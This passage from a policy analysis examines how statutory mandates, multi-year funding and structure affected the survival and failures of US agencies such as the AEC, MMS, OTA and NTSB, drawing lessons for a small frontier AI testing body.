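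A dedicated mandate is of little use if the next government closes the body that holds it. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official manual to trace 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) were gone. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article gives 62%. The average risk over all the years these agencies existed was just under 4% a year.

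Earlier scholars thought agencies almost never closed. In 1976 Kaufman counted only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but Lewis points out that the count covered agencies in existence in 1923 and 1973, so it missed any that opened and closed between those years.

Lewis estimated how various conditions change an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. A statutory basis roughly halved the rate compared with agencies that the executive had created alone. For example, halving a yearly risk of 4% to 2% would raise an agency's chance of lasting ten years from 66% to 82%.

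Party politics had effects of similar size. The hazard rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, because a threatened agency then has fewer powerful defenders. The risk was highest when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other. Lewis's published coefficients imply that an agency in this position had nearly five times the risk of one facing none of these conditions. He reports a smaller increase, 236%, because he adds the separate percentages, but effects in this kind of model multiply. In his survival estimates, agencies that went through such a change were about 20% less likely to last ten years.

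These results support giving an agency a statutory basis, but they probably overstate how much the statute itself protects it. Lewis argues that a statute should protect an agency because only Congress can undo it and because the agency can build support on the committees that authorise and fund it. But a coalition strong enough to pass the law may also be strong enough to defend the agency afterwards. An agency whose statute passed by a narrow vote might therefore be much less protected than the average suggests.

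Poor performance can also lead to closure, but politicians often disagree about the remedy. In the early 1950s, both US parties concluded that outside influence had affected lending at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Democrats wanted to reorganise it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics instead made enemies with its findings, as an AI testing office could. Its cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the bureau and moved its functions to two other services.

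As that example suggests, an agency's work often continues after the agency ends. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it outright, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The renaming of the US AI testing centre wouldn't have counted, because a new name alone wasn't enough. An agency would also count as surviving if the government kept its name and legal status but removed its best staff.

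The 2002 article left open whether agencies last longer when they are insulated from the president, for example by fixed terms for their leaders or limits on the president's power to dismiss them. In a later article, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis treated the relative durability of insulated agencies as a problem for presidents, who inherit bodies they can't easily direct. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows every agency in the Swedish executive from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the protections that earlier governments gave them. Formal independence could therefore protect a frontier AI body during one parliament but lead to its reorganisation in the next. Lewis suggested that detailed statutes, administrative procedures or budgetary devices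 might protect a policy better than the agency's structure does.

### Money that expires or arrives late

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) examines how the 30 September deadline for using one-year funds affects federal purchases from outside suppliers. Spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week therefore accounted for nearly 9% of the year's purchases, compared with 2% if spending were even.

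A surge in spending at the end of the year could be harmless, because careful managers keep some money back for emergencies and spend it on useful things if none occurs, and because large contracts can take most of a year to arrange. The quality of the purchases helps show whether the money was wasted. Liebman and Mahoney found that information technology (IT) projects bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings, as one would expect if managers with expiring money accept projects they would otherwise reject.

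Congress allows the Department of Justice to keep some unspent money for IT purchases in later years. Its year-end surge in IT spending was smaller than other departments', and its late projects didn't show the same fall in quality. This is close to a natural experiment, because the department has the same fiscal year as the others, follows broadly the same procurement rules and buys similar systems, but has a different rule about leftover money. If the calendar or the nature of IT contracts caused the fall in quality elsewhere, the department's late projects should have shown it too.

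The comparison isn't a true experiment because Congress didn't choose the department at random. Justice's purchases may have been better for other reasons, such as better IT managers or different habits, and data from a single department can't rule that out. The result also concerns how long an agency can spend money it already has, not how much it will receive next year, so it supports two-year or no-year appropriations more directly than a five-year funding promise.

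Late budgets also cause problems at the start of the fiscal year. In 2009 the GAO examined how six agencies coped with continuing resolutions, the stopgap budget laws. The agencies most often reported delays, particularly in hiring. Officials also described extra administrative work, such as issuing a short contract and then reissuing it when more money arrived. After a long stopgap, they had to spend the full year's money in the months that remained. Some said that multiyear funding made this easier.

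The GAO's findings describe how the harm happens but can't establish how large it is. They rest mostly on accounts from officials, who have an interest in blaming Congress for delays. Nearly every agency operates under the same stopgap at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group of agencies with on-time budgets. Still, the accounts fit the procurement evidence well. A stopgap that lasts until February leaves an agency less time to spend its money before the fiscal year ends in September, which should make rushed purchases more likely.

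### Long grants and interrupted grants

Evidence on longer funding comes mainly from science. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of biologists and medical researchers with different funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US charity, tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, came with short review cycles, set deliverables and little tolerance of failure at renewal. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the Hughes group consisted of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the study followed their work until 2006.

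The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already successful, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes scientists, a method called propensity-score weighting. They then compared the change in each group's output after the Hughes appointments, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new subjects.

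Researchers can match scientists only on traits they can observe. If the Hughes selectors could tell which of two equally published scientists was about to make a breakthrough, some of the programme's apparent benefit would come from their judgement. The programme also combines several advantages, including time, freedom to change direction, tolerance of failure and prestige. A government that copied only the length of the funding, while keeping fixed deliverables and strict yearly reviews, would have little reason to expect the same result.

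*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) better isolates the effect of funding timing by examining laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed before renewal. In laboratories that relied on a single R01, the NIH's standard research project grant, spending collapsed until the renewal came through. Other sources, such as bridge funding from universities, couldn't make up the difference, so the lead scientists were unable to pay their staff. These interruptions accounted for about 5% of all cases in the sample in which research staff had no job in the US. Laboratories with several R01s cut their spending only modestly, and an interruption had almost no effect on their staff's earnings.

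The contrast between the two kinds of laboratory makes funding gaps a more convincing cause than a general decline in science jobs. Laboratories with one grant may still differ in other ways, such as having younger leaders or riskier projects. A stand-alone public body with one budget line is in much the same position as a laboratory with one grant, while an office inside a large department can survive a late payment if its host will cover the salaries. Independence from a host could therefore make a funding gap more damaging, unless the new body has reserves or money that lasts beyond the year.

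### Applying the results to a small AI body

Most frontier AI bodies would barely affect the data on US agencies, because PART scores for whole agencies are weighted by funding. If a $10 million testing office sat inside a $1 billion agency and its score fell from 50 to zero, the agency's average would drop by half a point. Carrigan's 9.5-point gap therefore describes large organisations with established regulatory programmes. It is more relevant to an enforcer with hundreds of staff and a second duty to promote the industry than to a few dozen evaluators with no regulatory powers.

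Lewis left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the government's manual, and these categories cover much of what frontier AI bodies do. Small agencies ought to be easier to close, since fewer employees and members of the public will object. Lewis used whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget as a rough measure of size and found no clear effect in his main results, but the smallest offices weren't in the data. His finding on statutes should carry over better than his exact numbers, because one official can't repeal a law, whatever the agency's size. It carries over less well to Britain, where a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually change the law.

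Delayed hiring probably affects small offices more than large ones, especially if they are trying to expand. Suppose a new evaluator arrives 26 weeks after the office gets permission to hire. With a budget on 1 October, that person works 26 weeks of the fiscal year. A ten-week stopgap, about as long as the one that runs to 11 December 2026, cuts this to 16 weeks, a loss of nearly 40%. An agency of 10,000 people that hires mainly to replace leavers would be affected very little. An office that plans to grow from 30 people to 60 would lose 300 weeks of work, or almost six people's work for a year.

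Interrupted pay would also affect AI specialists differently from the research staff in the NIH study, some of whom ended up without a US job. An AI evaluator is more likely to get an offer from one of the companies whose models the office tests, so an interruption might do little harm to the evaluator and more to the office. If only three people understand how to test a model's ability to help with a pathogen, losing one of them can stop the work. The NIH results can't be used to estimate how often that would happen, because university laboratories don't usually compete for staff with the firms they examine.

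Long, flexible funding suits only part of the work. It suits a team developing new ways to detect deception in AI models, which, like the Hughes scientists, cannot know in advance which approach will succeed and may learn from early failures. A team with two weeks to test a model before release needs dependable methods, enough staff and a deadline that everyone respects, and tolerance for early failure could let a dangerous model through. A body with a few hundred staff can separate the two teams and fund them on different terms. In an office of thirty, the same people often do both jobs, and urgent tests are likely to take up the time that a long grant was meant to reserve for research.

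The year-end spending surge is a smaller risk for a testing office than for a department that buys a lot from suppliers, because a director can't usefully spend leftover salary money in the last week of September. Computing is the main exception. An office with unfilled posts may spend the savings on equipment or a long computing contract before the money expires, even though it lacks the staff to use them. If the office could carry the savings forward, it could hire those staff the following year.

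## Three agencies that failed, and why

Three US agencies left enough records to trace how a founding decision led to a particular failure and what else was going wrong at the time, which averages across many agencies can't show. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had the single job of advising Congress on technology, and it lost its funding in 1995. There is a serious alternative to the usual explanation of each failure.

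### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when nuclear work was mostly military. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to encourage the new industry and regulate its safety, while the AEC continued making nuclear weapons. According to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, the aim was to protect the public without requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry's growth. A short history from the NRC describes the AEC's three roles as "inseparable and incompatible".

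Promoting and regulating nuclear power were hard to separate in 1954 because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) or its contractors. A separate regulator would have had to borrow its experts from the agency it was checking. This argument weakened as companies and universities trained their own engineers.

The AEC's most damaging dispute concerned emergency core cooling. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the normal cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In tests in Idaho around the start of 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The test equipment was far smaller than a power reactor, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail, but it meant the AEC couldn't yet rely on its calculations. The AEC issued interim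 rules in June 1971 and kept licensing reactors.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had worked mainly on weapons and air pollution, became involved in reactor safety through a local dispute about the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, Dan Ford got the group's attention by pointing out that the AEC's own safety advisers expected Pilgrim to release too much radioactivity. The group then challenged the AEC's cooling rules at a public hearing that ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The AEC adopted stricter requirements in December 1973.

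The hearing also exposed how the AEC treated disagreement among its own experts. Some of its regulatory staff had advised against the interim rules, and researchers at its laboratories testified that they also had doubts. Alvin Weinberg, the director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, had pressed the AEC on safety and lost his post at the end of 1973, although he had also disagreed with it about which type of reactor to develop. In September 1974 a safety specialist at the Idaho laboratory resigned in protest, and the *New York Times* reported his accusations on its front page.

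The usual explanation is that an agency can't fairly judge the safety of a technology it is trying to promote. In its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) cited growing criticism of this conflict and called the AEC's Regulatory Division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and one laboratory worth $1.7 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion. But the committee's figures also show the division was growing quickly.

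| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development and regulation | Regulation alone | Regulation's share | Plants operating, under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1972 | $287 million | $27 million | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% | 247 |

The AEC's regulatory budget grew sixfold in five years, and spending per plant nearly doubled after inflation. The agency doesn't seem to have underfunded its regulators, though outside pressure explains part of the increase. A court decision had forced it to carry out fuller environmental reviews, so it hired more licensing staff.

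Control of safety research was a more serious problem than the budget. The 54 people who managed this research worked on the AEC's development side, and contractors carried it out, mostly in AEC facilities. Regulators who wanted another test of emergency cooling therefore depended on an organisation whose main job was to build the next reactor.

A rival explanation is that the industry grew faster than anyone's knowledge of reactor safety. Walker (2010), in a history that the NRC reissued, describes a "bandwagon market" for reactors and growing concern about their size before the cooling dispute. An independent regulator would have faced many of the same unanswered questions. The AEC also tightened its own cooling rules ten months before Congress voted to break it up, so outside scrutiny could correct an agency that both promoted and regulated reactors. But the AEC's design partly caused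 the gaps in knowledge, because its development side decided which safety research to fund. A regulator with its own research budget might have known more by 1971.

Safety work at the AEC suffered from competition between safety priorities as well as from the conflict with promotion. An internal AEC study, which the Senate committee cited, found that protection of bomb-grade material in private hands was "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft. One reason was that the Regulatory Division, which did nothing but regulate, gave this work lower priority than reactor safety.

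On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. The following January, the NRC took over regulation and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over development (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The energy crisis was a major reason for the split. President Nixon had wanted a single agency to direct energy research, and in November 1973 he asked Congress to consider it separately from his wider reorganisation plans so that it would pass quickly. His bill proposed little change for the regulators beyond a new name.

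The Senate committee added much of what made the new regulator independent. It gave the commission its own research office, because the commission would otherwise have had to rely on the development agency's staff or outside contractors. It also gave protection against theft its own director, equal in rank to the director of reactor safety. The White House budget office expected the commission's operating budget to be $125.4 million in fiscal year 1975, including $53 million for safety research. The committee estimated that the whole reorganisation would add only about $4 million a year in net costs, presumably because the AEC already funded much of this work.

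The committee also worried that the new research agency would favour nuclear power, since most of its staff and money came from the AEC. Its bill therefore guaranteed each civilian division at least 7% of civilian energy research funding unless Congress set a different policy. This ring-fence was meant to protect weak programmes such as solar power.

The split gave the NRC a new mandate, but nearly all its first staff came from the AEC. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Walker's *Three Mile Island* ranks the accident as the most important event in the first fifty years of US nuclear regulation. The emergency cooling system started as intended, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow of water. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had paid too much attention to equipment and too little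 to the people who ran it. The commission also found traces of the AEC's old promotional attitude in the NRC.

More recent critics say the NRC is too cautious. A 2024 law required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to license reactors faster. A regulator with only a safety mission is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity a new reactor would have produced, so it has reason to be too strict. The small number of reactors built since 1975 is weak evidence that the NRC has been too strict. The Senate committee had relied on a forecast of 1,000 US reactors by 2000, about ten times the number that existed by then, but utilities had also canceled orders because electricity demand grew more slowly and construction costs were high. Economists disagree about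 how much of those costs came from regulation.

The NRC has at least lasted. Wellock and Boyle's history ends in the early 1980s, when it survived efforts to dismantle it.

### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982 to remedy poor coordination, after congressional hearings on inefficient management of offshore oil. He merged revenue collection and regulation in one agency, which also handled leasing. The MMS was therefore responsible for an offshore oil field from the sale of drilling rights to the inspection of the rigs. Watt established it by departmental order, so it had no statutory basis.

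By 2010 the MMS had about 1,600 employees (Carrigan, *Reform in Real Time*). About 900 worked on the offshore programme, which covered roughly 40 million acres, and the agency collected about $13 billion a year (Mulligan, *Case Study*, 2011). The number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, but the number of inspectors didn't keep pace. A U.S. House hearing after the disaster covered the agency's difficulty recruiting qualified engineers and inspectors.

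On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out beneath 5,000 feet of water. The explosion killed 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved BP's plan without a thorough environmental review and later approved several changes to the well's design, some of which may have made it more dangerous.

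The agency's rules also had large gaps. Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to check that the seal holds. The MMS didn't require this test or set a procedure for it, and the Deepwater Horizon crew misread the results, which contributed to the blowout. The agency also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that sealed the well, according to the National Commission's 2011 report.

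The government decided to break up the MMS before it fully understood what was wrong with the agency. On 14 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar asked his department's inspector general to find out whether the agency's policies or practices had specific faults, according to the cover letter of the Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010). Salazar ordered the break-up five days later, and three days after that President Obama announced the national commission that would investigate the disaster.

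Salazar's reason was that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). Honigsberg's *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) likewise blamed the 1982 merger. The national commission also found that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Earlier reports by the inspector general had alleged that MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry.

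Carrigan, whose statistics on mixed regulators appeared earlier, argued that conflicting missions alone don't explain this failure. At a seminar reported by The Regulatory Review, he pointed out that most of the alleged misconduct had occurred in the revenue unit, which was separate from the safety offices in location and function. He also argued that if revenue collection had undermined safety regulation, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. For years before the disaster, Congress had focused on the agency's revenue work and paid little critical attention to its regulation.

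Carrigan's first point is strong. Revenue staff were seriously at fault for accepting gifts, but that doesn't explain why safety engineers elsewhere had failed to write a rule on pressure tests. The second is weaker, because legislators who watched only the revenue work could easily have missed any damage to safety. Their priorities may even have contributed to the problem without any revenue official interfering with an inspection, since managers could please Congress by collecting more revenue.

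His evidence also bears more on revenue than on leasing. An agency that wants to lease more seabed has a reason to approve drilling plans quickly, and strict safety reviews slow approvals down. Moving revenue collection to another office would leave this conflict in place.

The main rival explanation is political. Carrigan describes a long swing in national politics towards oil production before the disaster. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a scholar's blog, argues more narrowly that the MMS approved permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf states expected it to. If so, a separate safety agency would have answered to the same legislators and probably had the same small staff. It might still have made the neglect easier to see, since a tiny budget for a safety bureau is harder to overlook than one line in the MMS's budget.

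The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling placed the immediate blame on mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also considered regulation by the Minerals Management Service inadequate, but did not blame the agency alone. It found that political leaders had failed to give regulators the staff, expertise and independence they needed. The commission therefore called for regulators with political autonomy and technical skill, not just a reorganisation.

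Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* describes how the department divided the agency. One new bureau took leasing and environmental reviews, another took safety and enforcement, and an office under a different assistant secretary took revenue. The two bureaus had separate managers but still reported to the same assistant secretary, so the safety bureau was not independent of the department. In 2012 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *Oil and Gas Management* that key challenges remained after the reorganisation.

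On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior reunited the leasing and safety bureaus but left revenue separate. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, justifies the merger on the grounds that having two bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff, and required work to coordinate them. The order also attributes the disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to the organisation of the MMS. This is a fair account of the immediate causes, but it leaves out the national commission's call for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure.

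Some people who investigated the old arrangement have warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). It is too early to tell whether it will, and budget cuts may make the effect hard to isolate. The administration has proposed reducing the two bureaus' combined staff by 20% (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The new agency has already proposed looser rules for drilling in the Arctic, but it did so to carry out a presidential order (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). A separate safety bureau in the same department would probably have received the same order.

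### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to rely on the executive branch for expert advice about programmes it wanted to fund. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early warning of the benefits and harms of new technology. OTA had a dedicated mandate and a statutory basis, and its reports set out options without recommending one.

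OTA's founders tried to keep it neutral. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policy and appointed its director for up to six years. OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for it, or if the director decided to after consulting the board. OTA produced about 750 assessments, papers and other products over its lifetime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995. For most of this time Congress capped its permanent staff, at 143 from 1985, and OTA hired contractors for specialised work.

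Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised to shrink the government and chose OTA as one of the bodies to close. A House amendment would have moved OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which gives Congress quick answers on every subject, while cutting the budget for that work from $22 million to $15 million and eliminating 50 jobs. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the CRS, and the transfer didn't become law. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close down but never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still existed in law, with no board, staff or money.

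The most common complaint about OTA, even among its supporters, was probably that it was slow. A full study often took 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had made the decision they were meant to inform. An AI testing office that took as long would describe models that developers had already replaced. But OTA had been slow for years without losing its budget. Ron Packard, the House subcommittee chairman who led the case for closure, called its work good and its staff solid professionals, but argued that other agencies could do the same work.

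If Packard was right about duplication, those agencies should have filled the gap quickly. Congress asked for more studies from the National Academies, private scientific bodies that advise the government, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The GAO didn't publish its first technology assessment until 2002. Either OTA had been doing something different or Congress didn't want much of this work from anyone.

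Some Republicans also considered OTA biased, and its study of President Reagan's planned missile defence system became their main example. A 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control but accused some staff of trying to discredit the missile programme. OTA's defenders replied that the technology wouldn't work as promised. Even when its report is technically right, an office can lose the support of people whose policy the report undermines, and OTA's board didn't prevent this despite having equal numbers from each party.

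Annual funding made OTA easy to close, since Congress could end its work through a spending bill without debating whether to repeal its founding law. There is little sign that annual funding had weakened OTA before it closed. After inflation, its 1995 budget was only about 5% below its peak, and in some years Congress let it carry unused money forward. Multi-year funding would probably only have delayed the closure. Republicans kept control of the House until 2007, so the funding would have had to be guaranteed for twelve years to outlast the majority that closed the office.

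Weak political support is therefore the best explanation, and support was weak in both parties. Democrats controlled both houses from 2007 to 2010 without reopening OTA. In 2007 a Senate committee considered a separate assessment body but decided that Congress couldn't afford one. Slow reports probably contributed, because they left few members of Congress depending on OTA's work.

Because the law remained in force, supporters could try to revive OTA with funding alone. The House voted $6 million for this in its 2020 spending bill, but the final act left it out. This kind of revival is possible, since ACUS, the body on administrative procedure, also lost its funding in 1995 and returned in 2009 with $1.5 million. A revived OTA would also need a new congressional board, a director, staff and offices. In 2019 an expert panel working for Congress declined to evaluate the option. One member explained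 that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to restore OTA, and he doubted it would support a new one for long.

### Technology assessment inside the GAO

The GAO gradually took over some of OTA's work. It began with a pilot project, budgeted at up to $500,000, to study fingerprint and other biometric checks at the border. It published that study in November 2002. By April 2020 it had produced 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 products a year, but many of those were short papers, so the gap in full studies was smaller.

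A 2018 *Washington Post* editorial, which the Congressional Research Service cites, argued that the GAO's culture centred on audits and investigations and that it had too few permanent subject experts for legislators to consult. Other critics noted that its technology reports gave few policy options. Wilson's theory of agency culture would predict these problems in an agency whose older mission was auditing, because auditors learn to check whether a programme has followed its rules, while technology assessors have to imagine what might happen next.

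Congress also held back the GAO's assessment work. For 2005 the GAO asked for $545,000 to hire four people and finish one assessment a year, but the House committee didn't address the request. The House also rejected a proposal for a $30 million assessment centre. A Senate committee told the GAO to take on only studies that the leaders of both houses supported. This period therefore doesn't show how much the GAO would have done if Congress had wanted more.

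A better test came in 2018, when Congress encouraged the GAO to create a more prominent science and technology office and told it to submit a plan for expansion. The GAO set up a team of 49 in 2019 and planned to expand it to 70 by the end of that fiscal year, and eventually to as many as 140. These figures overstate how many people worked on technology assessment, because the team also had other duties, such as auditing federal science programmes. Even so, the fast start suggests that lack of demand and money had limited the work more than the GAO's habits had.

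The GAO also gave the team political protection that OTA had lacked, because Congress needs the GAO for other reasons. From the start, the team could use the GAO's reputation, audit methods and standing contract with the National Academies. But it had no statutory mandate of its own for technology assessment and relied on instructions that Congress attached to yearly spending bills. Technology assessment survived inside a general-purpose agency but stayed small for almost two decades.

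### The three faults compared

| Case | Split responsibility | Short-term funding | Older or conflicting mission | Strongest other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | No, one agency held both jobs | Little sign of harm | Yes, mainly through control of safety research | Reactors grew faster than knowledge of their safety |
| MMS | No, the 1982 merger was meant to cure it | Too little money, but no clear sign that its duration mattered | Partly, since Congress watched revenue and leasing rewarded speed | Political pressure for more drilling |
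| OTA | Alleged duplication, with little support from later events | Made closure easier but didn't cause it | No, it had a dedicated mandate | Weak support in both parties |
| GAO technology team (partial success) | Little sign | Small sums and yearly instructions slowed growth | Partly, through its audit culture | Low demand from Congress |

These cases can't show how often each fault leads to failure, because this section includes only agencies that failed. Mixed mandates are also common among regulators that never cause a scandal. In Carrigan's cross-agency data, 38 of the 49 regulators had other duties as well, so two regulators picked at random would both have mixed mandates about 60% of the time. Finding mixed mandates at both the AEC and the MMS is therefore weak evidence that mixed mandates cause failure. Details of the cases, such as who controlled the AEC's safety research, are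 stronger evidence.

Hindsight adds another bias, because investigators who know that an agency failed will look for faults in its design. Politicians also have a reason to blame the design, since they can reorganise an agency faster than they can train inspectors. The record also leaves out the failures that agencies prevented. If a mixed agency's engineers had stopped a dangerous well because they knew the oil field from their leasing work, no national commission would have written about it.

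## Agencies with protected mandates or multi-year money

When Congress closed OTA, it took away the money but left the founding law in force. A statutory basis can therefore give a body legal permanence and still leave it unable to do any work. The body also needs secure money, meaning funds it can count on beyond the current year, and operating freedom, meaning it can hire, buy, choose its projects and publish without permission from a host or a minister. Legislators write these three protections as separate clauses and can grant one while refusing the others, though a call for a "protected" AI agency can easily conflate them.

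### The transport safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. The law described the board as independent, but Congress expected it to have fewer than 300 staff and thought a large department could handle its personnel and budget work more cheaply. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so the board would sometimes have to blame another part of its own department for a crash.

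The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, describes how officials had interfered with the board. In October 1970 the heads of the FAA asked to rewrite the board's accident reports before publication. They disliked a draft that gave the FAA some responsibility for a 1969 mid-air collision in which more than 80 people died. The board refused. White House aides then had its executive director forced out and replaced by a former Senate aide, who knew nothing about aviation safety and told the staff that the board wasn't independent. In March 1973 a department official warned that Republican members could be "disciplined" if the annual report again questioned the board's place in the department.

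None of this proves that the department changed any investigation's findings. Three of the five members wrote that they knew of no attempt by the Transportation Secretary to influence the board's reports, and the committee partly credited the board for the country's good aviation safety record. The damage to staffing and trust was clearer. In its 1971 annual report, the board had argued that looking dependent was nearly as harmful as being dependent, because people would doubt its conclusions.

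The *Independent Safety Board Act of 1974* separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, effective April 1975. The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party, according to the clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *General organization*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the board must send Congress a copy of its budget requests and prepared testimony when it sends them to the White House, and no other agency may insist on reviewing them first. Congress therefore sees what the board asked for, even if the president proposes a smaller budget.

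The NTSB has no power to regulate or punish anyone, so its influence depends on what others do with its recommendations. Under the U.S. Code, the Transportation Secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days, either accepting it and giving a timetable or explaining the refusal. The board publishes the answer. It can also subpoena witnesses and documents, so its investigations don't depend on a company's goodwill. A voluntary AI testing office that copied only the duty to respond would still need companies to cooperate.

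Some organisations act on the NTSB's concerns before it finishes an investigation. In October 2024 a streetcar near Boston derailed after its operator passed a red signal at 26 miles per hour over the limit. Investigators couldn't tell why, because the streetcar had no cameras. They raised this with the transit authority, which began fitting cameras to all its streetcars the following April, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board also issued urgent recommendations within about two months of the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

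NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* reports that recipients carried out 82% of the board's more than 12,700 closed recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone, but it probably overstates the board's influence. It leaves out open recommendations, which numbered 1,143 in September 2025. The board also judges whether a response is good enough, and some recipients would have made the change anyway. The figure doesn't compare the years before and after 1975, so it can't show how much independence raised the rate.

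Thorough investigations take time. The board took a year to finish its work on the Washington collision and 17 months to report on a panel that came off a Boeing 737 in flight. That is too slow for frontier AI, so a similar body for AI would rely heavily on urgent recommendations.

Independence did not give the board secure funding. The committee's bill even replaced an open-ended authorisation with sums for three named years. The board still depends on an annual appropriation. NTSB's *Draft FY 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) puts this at $145 million for fiscal year 2026, with about 72% going on staff. The board has requested $42 million to move its headquarters, which would remain available until September 2031, but it requests money for salaries one year at a time.

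Independence also didn't give the NTSB full control over hiring. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), staff numbers fell from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 in September 2025 because people left during a government-wide hiring freeze, even though the board's appropriation rose by $5 million over the same period. In April 2026, one of the board's five seats was empty and two members were serving beyond the end of their terms, since a statute can't make a president fill the seats it creates.

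### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines can be sold in the United States. In the late 1980s its median time to approve a new drug was 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017), and drug companies, consumer groups and the FDA all thought this too long. But the FDA had resisted charging companies user fees for decades. A history by Woodcock and Junod describes a 1983 study in which the agency repeated its doubts about whether such fees were wise or feasible. Congress introduced the fees in 1992.

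The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry representatives agree on performance goals, such as the share of applications the agency will review within a set time. Congress then decides whether to renew the fees. It has renewed them six times, in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), by the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, describes strong support from both parties each time. The current cycle runs to September 2027.

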